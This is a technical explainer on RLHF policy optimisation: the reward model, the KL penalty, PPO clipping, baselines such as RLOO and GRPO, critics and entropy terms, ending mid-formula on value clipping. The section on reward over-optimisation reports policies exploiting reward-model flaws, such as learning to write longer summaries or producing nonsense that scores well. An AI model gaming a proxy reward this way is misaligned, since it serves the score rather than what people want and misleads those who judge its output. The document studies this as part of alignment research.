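# Value functions and entropy regularisation in RLHF policy optimisation

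## What RLHF optimises and where the two terms enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that people can recognise but find hard to write down as a rule, such as a helpful reply or a good summary. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with enabling ChatGPT's success and describes it as now one part of "post-training", the longer process that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

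RLHF's training algorithms come from older work on games and simulated robots, and they brought with them a value function and an entropy term. The value function predicts how much reward a response will earn, and the training code compares the actual reward with that prediction. The entropy term gives the model a bonus for keeping its choices spread out, so that it goes on trying different answers. The textbook loss includes both. RLHF code usually keeps the value function and omits the entropy term, probably in part because RLHF has its own penalty with some of the same effect.

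### Three stages and one objective

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, follows a three-stage recipe that became standard. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, hired labellers write good answers to prompts, and a pretrained model learns to imitate them. In the second, labellers rank between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. In the third, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to raise its scores. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the labellers' preferences affected it only through the reward model. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in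 about 85% of comparisons.

The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only differences between scores matter here. A gap of 1 amounts to a prediction that the labeller will choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

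In the reinforcement learning stage the language model goes by the name of the policy, $\pi_\theta$, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. A frozen copy from the start of this stage serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\right].$$

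The first term is the proxy reward, which stands in for what people actually want. The second penalises the policy for making a response more likely than the reference model would. The difference between the two log-probabilities is called the log ratio. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the policy has drifted and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

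*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, gives two reasons for this KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it "acts as an entropy bonus" because the KL divergence contains an entropy term.

### The basic policy gradient

A response is a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so calculus offers no way to ask how the score would change if the text changed slightly. REINFORCE, the oldest policy gradient method, goes round the problem by differentiating the probability of the text. Write $R(x,y)$ for the whole bracket in the objective and fix one prompt. Then

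$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y) = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The KL penalty makes $R$ depend on $\theta$ too, but this dependence only adds a multiple of $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. Code can therefore treat $R$ as a constant when differentiating. The last line is an average over the policy's samples, so we can estimate it by generating responses and scoring them.

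The algorithm samples a response, finds the change to the weights that would make it more likely, and takes a step in that direction, with a size proportional to the response's reward. A negative reward reverses the step.

A toy case shows why this works and why it is noisy. The policy can give only two responses, A with reward 3 and B with reward 1, and currently picks each half the time. Drawing A raises A's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 1.5 times the learning rate, and drawing B lowers it by 0.5 times the learning rate. The average change is +0.5 times the learning rate, which correctly favours A. But because B's reward is also positive, half of all draws push the policy towards the worse response. Subtracting a baseline, which is a prediction of the reward, removes much of this noise without altering the average change. The reward minus the baseline is called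 the advantage.

### One action or many

Text generation can be described in terms of states, actions and rewards in two ways. The first treats each token as an action. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach for dialogue. The state $s_t$ is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and appending that token gives the new state. The second treats the whole response as a single action that earns a single reward, a one-shot choice known in reinforcement learning as a bandit problem.

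For plain REINFORCE the choice makes no difference. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens,

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

so giving every token the full reward yields exactly the whole-response gradient. The framings part ways once a value function enters. With tokens as actions, the prediction can change midway through a response, and each token gets an advantage of its own. With the response as the action, there is one advantage, and the code copies it to every token. As Lambert's online edition of the same textbook notes, methods without a learned value network generally work in this second way, among them Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt.

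Actual systems mix the two framings. The InstructGPT paper calls its environment a bandit, yet it applies the KL penalty at each token and trains a value function. In both framings, RLHF code almost always sets the discount factor to 1, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The score belongs to the whole response, and there is no good reason to credit its opening words less than its closing ones.

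### PPO and its full loss

Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated steps on the plain policy gradient often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy, PPO, became the usual algorithm for RLHF. It follows the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the batch was written,

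$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

and maximises the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising that probability up to 0.12 and goes flat beyond. If its advantage is negative, the objective rewards lowering it to 0.08 and no further. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided: when the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays on and pulls it back.

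Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39, worse than random, without clipping.

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further from the old one, but it puts no hard limit on the ratio or the KL divergence, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. Lambert's statement that it ensures the policy "cannot change too drastically in a single update" is therefore too strong. Because all tokens share the same weights, a token's probability can change through updates for other tokens even when its own gradient is zero. If the code takes only one gradient step per batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect, provided that dropout (the random disabling of units during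 training) is off. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, turns dropout off because otherwise the ratios do not start at 1.

The full PPO objective of 2017 adds the two terms that are the subject here:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t(\theta)-c_1\big(V(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2+c_2\,H_t\Big].$$

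The squared error trains the critic, the network that estimates the value function $V$, towards a target computed from observed rewards. It affects the policy directly only if policy and critic share weights; otherwise the critic's influence runs entirely through the advantages. $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution,

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

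summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the policy is certain of the next token, about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, and about 10.8 when 50,000 tokens are all equally likely. "The entropy" of a policy usually means the average of $H_t$ over the tokens of its responses.

That convention is not universal, which matters when reading training curves. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in a widely used open library, lists two entropy measures. The first is the average of $H_t$, computed from the full next-token distribution during the policy update. The second is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the sampled tokens over the whole response, computed before the update. This sum grows with length. For example, fifty tokens at an average entropy of 1 give about 1 on the first measure and about 50 on the second.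 If a policy learns to write longer answers, the summed measure can rise even as the policy's next-token distributions become narrower.

### What language-model code keeps

Even in the 2017 experiments, Schulman and colleagues did not always use the full loss. They set $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0.01$ for Atari games. In the robot comparison they used no entropy bonus, and $c_1$ had no effect because the policy and critic were separate networks.

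Most RLHF code looks more like the robot setup, with no entropy bonus but with an added KL penalty to the reference model. Hugging Face's trainer has settings for the clip range, value coefficient and KL coefficient, but none for an entropy bonus; it only logs entropy. Lambert's example PPO code adds a value loss to the clipped term but no entropy bonus. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes a rival algorithm and compares it with PPO on the Reddit summarisation task, lists no entropy coefficient for PPO.

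| Setup | Source of reward | Clip range $\epsilon$ | Value coefficient $c_1$ | Entropy coefficient $c_2$ | KL coefficient $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues, Atari | Game score | 0.1, falling to 0 | 1 | 0.01 | None |
| Schulman and colleagues, robot tasks | Simulator | 0.2 (best of three) | No effect | None | None |
| *REBEL*, its PPO runs | Reward model | 0.2 | 0.1 | None listed | 0.05 |
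| Hugging Face, defaults | Reward model | 0.2 | 0.1 | No such setting | 0.05 |

Some language-model training still uses the entropy bonus. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) describes PPO and GRPO runs that include it in the loss. Those runs had no reward model. Instead, an automatic check gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was incorrect.

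An entropy term can also go into the reward instead of the loss. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) puts it there, following the way standard code handles the KL penalty. An entropy bonus in the loss acts directly on the distribution at each token position, whereas entropy in the reward affects the policy through returns and advantages, so an early token can get credit for entropy at later positions.

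### Where the KL penalty goes

Standard PPO code for RLHF breaks the KL penalty up by token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) spells out the arrangement, which amounts to

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t=T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each token's reward subtracts that token's share of the penalty, and the reward for the last token, $T$, also includes the reward model's entire score. Over the whole response, these rewards sum to the bracketed expression in the objective.

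In an invented example with $\beta=0.05$, a four-token response scores 2.0 and has log ratios of 0.5, −0.2, 1.0 and 0.3. The token rewards are then −0.025, +0.010, −0.050 and 1.985, which sum to 1.92. The second token earns a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. Individual log ratios can have either sign, but their average under the policy cannot be negative. The return, meaning the total reward from a given token to the end, is 1.92 at the first token and 1.985 at the last. Almost all of it comes from the score, which is unknown until the response is finished but which the critic must learn to predict from partial text.

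The score has to come from the end of the response. Huang and colleagues take it at the end-of-sequence token, which the model generates to mark that it has finished. Their reward model also produces a number at every earlier position, but those numbers are almost always negative and are poor indicators of quality. In one of their examples, they range from about −7 to 0.24 before a final score of 0.65. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of any response that never reaches an end-of-sequence token.

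This KL penalty is easy to confuse with PPO's clipping, since both concern how far the policy has moved. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, perhaps a few gradient steps earlier, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model from before reinforcement learning began. A policy can take small steps for thousands of batches and still end up very far from the reference model. GRPO in its usual form applies the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so the penalty never enters the advantage.

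### When the proxy comes apart from quality

The policy's distance from its starting point matters because the reward model only approximates true quality, and a policy trained to raise its score will learn from the model's errors as well as from what it gets right. Reward over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that in bad cases the policy exploits the reward model's imperfections and produces nonsense.

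The Reddit summarisation project trained policies with PPO against an early version of its reward model, using different values of $\beta$ so that some policies drifted much further than others. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. Tests also found at least one exploitable flaw in the project's reward models. When labellers edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, other people chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries, although this does not prove that length caused the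 decline.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality, because human labels at every step of training would be expensive. It trains policies against a separate proxy reward model, so it can chart the gap between the two models' scores as drift grows.

### Rewards from a checker

Much of the recent evidence on value functions and entropy comes from a neighbouring method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy, the gradient and often the code are the same as in RLHF, but the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. A checker is much harder to exploit than a reward model. It can pass a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, but fluent padding won't get a wrong answer accepted, so a longer search for reward mostly finds better answers.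 Against a reward model, the same search also finds answers that the model overrates. A technique that keeps the policy exploring may therefore clearly help in RLVR but have mixed effects in RLHF. A checker's reward is also often 0 or 1, while a reward model gives graded scores, which changes how noisy the updates are and what a critic has to predict. Lambert observes that many RLVR setups switch the KL penalty off entirely. This removes the entropy bonus that the penalty includes, so maintaining entropy depends more on a separate entropy term than it would in a typical RLHF run.

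## Subtracting a baseline to reduce variance

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so one reward model may give two answers scores of 1 and 0 while another, with identical preferences, gives them 11 and 10. The expected policy gradient is the same for both, but single-sample estimates of it are far noisier with the second.

Suppose the policy samples each of two answers half the time, and their rewards are 11 and 10. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the first answer's logit is 0.5 when the policy samples the first answer and −0.5 when it samples the second. REINFORCE multiplies this derivative by the reward, or by the reward minus the baseline when a baseline is used.

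| Baseline | Sample if first answer drawn | Sample if second answer drawn | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 27.56 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10.5 + δ | 0.25 − δ/2 | 0.25 + δ/2 | 0.25 | δ²/4 |

Without a baseline, the standard deviation is 5.25, or 21 times the signal. Averaging 441 samples would only reduce the noise to the size of the signal. With a baseline of 10.5, a single sample gives the exact answer. The baseline doesn't have to be very accurate, because one that is off by a point still removes 99% of the variance.

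### The proof and its condition

The mean stays at 0.25 in every row, and this is no accident of the numbers. For a fixed prompt $x$ and any number $b$ that is the same whichever response the policy draws,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Subtracting $b$ from the reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The proof does not require $b$ to be a good prediction, so a bad baseline does not bias the gradient estimate, though it does add noise.

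The step that can fail is moving $b$ outside the sum. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, state the condition for a baseline at token $t$ that uses the text so far, $h_t=(x,y_{<t})$, and some extra information $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(h_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big]=0.$$

This holds whenever $z$ is independent of the token $y_t$ given $h_t$. Independence is sufficient but not necessary, since the expectation could be zero even when $z$ and $y_t$ are dependent given $h_t$.

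A baseline for a token can thus use the prompt, the tokens before it and a reference answer hidden from the policy. It can also use other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards, as long as the policy sampled them independently. It must not use the token itself, later tokens, the response's own reward or any feedback the response produces. A baseline for a whole response must not use any part of that response. For example, a baseline equal to the response's own reward would make every advantage zero, which would remove all the variance but also the entire learning signal.

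A baseline can depend on the sampled response in ways that are easy to miss. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) predicts the baseline from the policy's internal activations, including those from after it has written its reasoning. Using that prediction for the same response would bias the gradient, so the method samples two responses per prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other's activations.

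A baseline can depend on the action, but the gradient of its expected value is then no longer zero and must be added back. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) examined several such methods on simulated control tasks. The learned action-dependent baselines did not noticeably reduce variance compared with ordinary ones. The gains reported in earlier papers came from implementation details that introduced bias.

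### From one average to a value for every prefix

The simplest baseline is a running average of all rewards so far in training. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a strong choice for RLHF with a learned reward model, given that it has no parameters to train. It removes the arbitrary offset in the scores but ignores differences between prompts. If responses to an easy prompt average 9, responses to a hard one average 3, and the running average is 6, nearly every response to the easy prompt gets a positive advantage and nearly every response to the hard one gets a negative advantage. In the two-answer example, a baseline that is off by 3 reduces the variance from 27.56 to 2.25, but the standard deviation is still 1.5, six times the signal.

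The next refinement is to use a separate average for each prompt. Ideally this would be the value function at the prompt, $V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$, but its exact value is unknown. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) estimates it for checker rewards by keeping a tally of right and wrong answers to each prompt. Older results lose weight in the tally, and they lose it faster when the policy has changed more. The code subtracts the existing estimate from the current response's reward before adding that response to the tally, so the baseline is independent of the response. This method needs one response per visit to a prompt, but it works best when training returns to the same prompts.

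An average over a few responses is noisy. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), also about checker rewards, pulls each prompt's average towards the average for the whole batch. The pull is stronger when prompts have similar averages, because the batch average is then a better estimate of each prompt's true average.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) gets its estimate on the spot. The policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt, and each response's baseline is the mean reward of the others:

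$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-b_i,\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The other responses are independent of response $i$, so a baseline computed from them leaves the gradient estimate unbiased. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that this baseline also adapts as the policy changes, but requires generating more text.

GRPO uses the mean of the whole group, $\bar R=\frac1K\sum_j R_j$. That mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the independence condition. The damage turns out to be harmless. Since $K\bar R=R_i+(K-1)b_i$,

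$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i-b_i)=\frac{K-1}{K}\,A_i^{\text{RLOO}}.$$

For example, take four responses with rewards 4, 2, 1 and 1. The RLOO advantages are 2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33. Subtracting the group mean of 2 gives 2, 0, −1 and −1, which are three quarters as large. If every prompt has the same number of responses, a slightly higher learning rate compensates. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends coding RLOO with the shared mean, which is more convenient, and dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$. When the KL penalty is in the loss, as it usually is in GRPO, the smaller advantages shrink the reward term but not the penalty, so the penalty still counts for slightly more.

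All of these baselines give every token in a response the same advantage. The last refinement is to use a separate value for each partial response, $V(x,y_{<t})$, which usually comes from a critic trained to predict the return. For example, suppose the policy solves a mathematics problem half the time. A good first token raises the chance of success to 0.9, then a wrong token cuts it to 0.1, and the final answer earns a reward of 0. With the value as baseline, the first token gets an advantage of −0.5, the wrong token −0.9 and the tokens after it −0.1. A prompt-level baseline would give all of them −0.5. The wrong token now gets the most negative advantage, but the good first token's advantage is still negative, which only averaging over many responses corrects.

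A critic can also use information that the policy lacks. In tasks with automatic checks, Venkatraman and colleagues gave critics reference answers or other responses from the group. Policies trained with these critics earned more reward than policies trained with ordinary critics. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the critic was given the solved grid and no longer had to infer whether a half-filled one could be completed.

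### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO in its original form has a further step:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Within one group $\sigma$ is a single positive number, so dividing by it changes the length of that prompt's update and leaves the direction alone. A training batch adds up the updates from many prompts, however, and there the lengths decide which prompts count most.

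If rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of the $K$ responses are correct, $\sigma=\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the group's update is the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, multiplied by $\sigma$. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. Dividing therefore doubles the update from a group of eight with four correct answers and roughly triples it for a group of eight with only one.

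In large groups, the extra weight approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. This is 2 when $p$ is 50% and about 4.6 when $p$ is 5% or 95%. The division thus changes the training objective from the average of $p$ across prompts to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which is steepest when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for one language model. In the large-group limit, very easy and very hard problems (success rates above 90% or below 10%) contribute 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because such problems often produce groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and those groups contribute nothing to the gradient.

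It is less clear how much this matters in real training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using a checker. After 80 steps, a variant that dropped both this division and GRPO's division by response length reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The gap between the methods was about as large as the difference between the two runs, and 80 steps is a short training run.

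Some training code discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples replacements. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this distorts the advantages in the remaining groups, and that dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't correct the distortion. For a prompt with a 99% success rate and groups of eight, a correct answer's true advantage is 0.01, but every remaining group contains at least one wrong answer, so the advantage before division is at least 0.125. The discarded groups would have added zero to the gradient, so for a single prompt, leaving them out makes the average update larger without changing its direction.

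With a learned reward model, dividing by $\sigma$ can also make a score difference that may be noise count as much as a clear preference. In a group of two, scores of 2.00 and 2.01 produce advantages of −1 and +1, and so do scores of 1 and 5. With graded scores, the guarantee about direction still holds for each sampled group, but groups with an outlier have a larger $\sigma$ and so get less weight, which means the direction of the average over many groups can change somewhat. Xu and Ding divide all advantages in a batch by one shared standard deviation, which avoids reweighting prompts within the batch.

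### Why the expected reward is not quite the best baseline

Since no valid baseline changes the expected gradient, the usual standard for the best one is the least variance. Write $g(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Minimising the variance for one prompt means minimising $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2\|g\|^2]$, and setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|g\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]}.$$

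This is an average reward in which responses with large gradients count for more, since an error in the baseline does more harm there. It differs from the plain expected reward by

$$b^*-V(x)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,\|g\|^2)}{\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]}.$$

The variance-minimising baseline $b^*$ equals the expected reward when reward and squared gradient size are uncorrelated. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter's *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* also gives the variance added by using a different baseline. For a single prompt, a baseline $b$ adds $\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the minimum variance. In the two-answer example, the squared gradient size is always 0.25, so the added variance is δ²/4.

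The expected reward and the minimum-variance baseline can differ when actions have unequal probabilities. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, consider two actions with rewards 1 and 0, where the policy picks the better one with probability $p$. The expected reward is $p$, but the baseline with zero variance is $1-p$. The rarer action has the larger log-probability gradient, so the zero-variance baseline is closer to that action's reward.

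If we add 10 to both rewards and set $p=0.9$, the expected reward is 10.9 and the best baseline is 10.1. The variance is 9.18 with no baseline, 0.058 with the expected reward as the baseline and zero with the best baseline. The expected reward therefore removes more than 99% of the variance, which is what people usually mean when they call it near-optimal. With the original rewards of 1 and 0, however, the variance with no baseline is 0.0009, lower than the 0.058 with the expected reward. The expected reward is a safe choice when rewards have a large offset or are only weakly related to gradient size, but it isn't guaranteed to reduce variance in other cases.

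The baseline that minimises variance does not always lead to the best final policy. Chung and colleagues construct a three-action problem for natural policy gradient, a variant of the basic method that rescales its steps. In this problem, the minimum-variance baseline can lead the policy to settle on a worse action, while a baseline with higher variance leads it to the best action with probability 1.

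Papers on language models often skip this distinction. Xu and Ding, for instance, call the value function the baseline that minimises variance. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the long-run average reward is the best constant baseline in a limiting case. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) repeats the general derivation and states that the mean reward is not optimal.

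The main obstacle to using $b^*$ is the extra computation needed to find the size of each response's gradient. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that a naive version needs a second backward pass, which roughly doubles the backward-pass computation. Its own method needs only one pass, in which it accumulates the gradients with and without their rewards, then combines the two sums.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, avoid the gradient calculation by estimating each token's squared gradient from the policy's probabilities:

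$$\hat w_t=1-2\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2.$$

The estimate is near zero for a token that the policy was almost certain to choose. The baseline at position $t$ averages the group's returns, weighting each response by the sum of its $\hat w$ values up to that point. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with this baseline, a checker and groups of 16 responses reached a peak score of 30.3% on the AIME 2025 competition problems, compared with 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO. A simpler version with one weighted average per group reached 30.1%, so most of the gain on this test did not require a separate baseline for each position.

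Including a response's own reward in the baseline shrinks its advantage by a factor that depends on the response's share of the total weight. Li and colleagues regard the resulting bias as negligible, as in GRPO, but here the factor differs between responses, so no change to the learning rate can undo it.

### What no baseline can supply

Even a perfect baseline leaves some variance. Tucker and colleagues split the variance of the policy gradient into three parts, which come from the choice of states, the choice of action and what happens after the action. A baseline that depends only on the state reduces the part from the choice of action. If a whole response counts as one action and its score is fixed, nothing happens after the action, so the remaining part comes from which prompts are in the batch.

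Group baselines can make that remaining noise worse. Choi and colleagues consider a fixed budget of $B$ responses with $m$ per prompt, for which the covariance of the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}+\frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}.$$

The first term comes from differences among responses to the same prompt, and the second from differences between prompts. Raising $m$ from 1 to 8 multiplies the second term by eight, because the batch covers an eighth as many prompts. An experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model with checker rewards, using equally good baselines in both conditions, confirmed the effect. More responses per prompt improve a group baseline but make the batch less varied.

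A baseline also adds no information about which responses are good, because that comes only from the rewards. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the group mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from them. Predicting the failure more accurately would not show the policy what a correct answer looks like. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of Big-Math problems would give a group of eight answers that are all correct or all wrong. A baseline cannot correct a flawed reward model either. If the reward model overrates long answers, that error is part of the expected gradient, and a good baseline lets the policy learn it from fewer samples.

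## Training a critic and computing token-level advantages

A critic can give each token its own baseline, but training it adds a second learning problem to the same run. This problem is harder than it looks because the values the critic should predict change whenever the policy does.

### A language model with one output

A critic is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with a value head. The value head turns the model's internal state at each position into a single number, whereas the original layer produced a score for every token in the vocabulary. The state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over a prompt and response produces a value for every partial response.

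The critic can share weights with the policy or be a separate network. In a blog post on OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, Huang and colleagues describe a shared design, in which the value head sits on top of the policy. The head's weights start at zero, so its first predictions are all zero. Sharing saves the memory of an extra model, but the value loss then also changes the weights that produce the text. The coefficient $c_1$ in PPO's loss sets how strongly it affects them.

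With separate networks, the coefficient only rescales the critic's gradient, and an optimiser such as Adam cancels most of that rescaling because it normalises gradients. But separate networks need more memory. Zheng and colleagues, for example, had to coordinate a policy, a critic, a reward model and a reference model. Hugging Face offers a class that adds a value head to a language model, but its PPO trainer takes the value model as a separate argument.

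### Starting weights and pre-training

A separate critic can start from the weights of the reward model, which already maps a prompt and response to a number. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) describes this as common practice in RLHF. The alternative is to start from the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning and add a randomly initialised value head.

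A reward model, though, scores a finished response, whereas a critic has to predict the outcome from any point in an unfinished one. Zheng and colleagues noted this mismatch in 2023 and tested whether it mattered, using a seven-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model and a learned reward model. Critics initialised from the reward model and from the fine-tuned model led to similar results, differing only in how stable the early updates were.

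Pre-training the critic helped more. The critic first trains alone, on responses from a fixed policy, until its loss is low. Zheng and colleagues found that this made later training steadier. They interpret the usual early fluctuations as a sign that the run is mostly fitting the critic, while the policy has no consistent direction to move in. Their final recipe initialises the critic from the reward model and pre-trains it, which they recommend instead of a learning-rate warm-up.

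### What the critic predicts

The critic's target is the return, which in standard RLHF includes future KL penalties as well as the reward model's score. Those penalties were small in the earlier four-token example, but they grow as the policy drifts from the reference model. With $\beta=0.05$, a response whose log ratios sum to 20 incurs a penalty of 1.0, which can be as large as the difference in score between a good answer and a mediocre one.

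Before the policy is updated, it is identical to the reference model and the KL penalties are zero, so the critic learns to predict only the score during pre-training. It has to learn the KL penalties later, during the main run. If the KL penalty is in the loss, as in GRPO, or absent, as in many RLVR setups, the return is the final score. With a checker that gives 0 or 1, the value of a partial response is then the probability that the policy will finish it correctly.

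Many implementations also rescale the rewards, so the critic's predictions are in the rescaled units. OpenAI's 2019 code divides the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation. Zheng and colleagues use the historical mean and variance of the reward model's scores to normalise and clip them before adding the KL penalty.

The usual loss is the squared error,

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_t\big[(V(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}})^2\big].$$

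A single return is a poor estimate of the average, but the prediction that minimises squared error over many returns is their average. If half the continuations of a partial response earn 1 and half earn 0, the loss is smallest at 0.5. For rewards of 0 or 1, Venkatraman and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss, which treats the prediction as a probability, and they saw a small improvement over squared error in early experiments. This loss cannot be applied directly to reward model scores, which have no fixed range.

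### Value clipping

Much PPO code also limits how far the critic can move on one batch. The clipped prediction and the loss are

$$V^{\text{clip}}=V_{\text{old}}+\operatorname{clip}(V-V_{\text{old}},-\epsilon_v,\epsilon_v),$$

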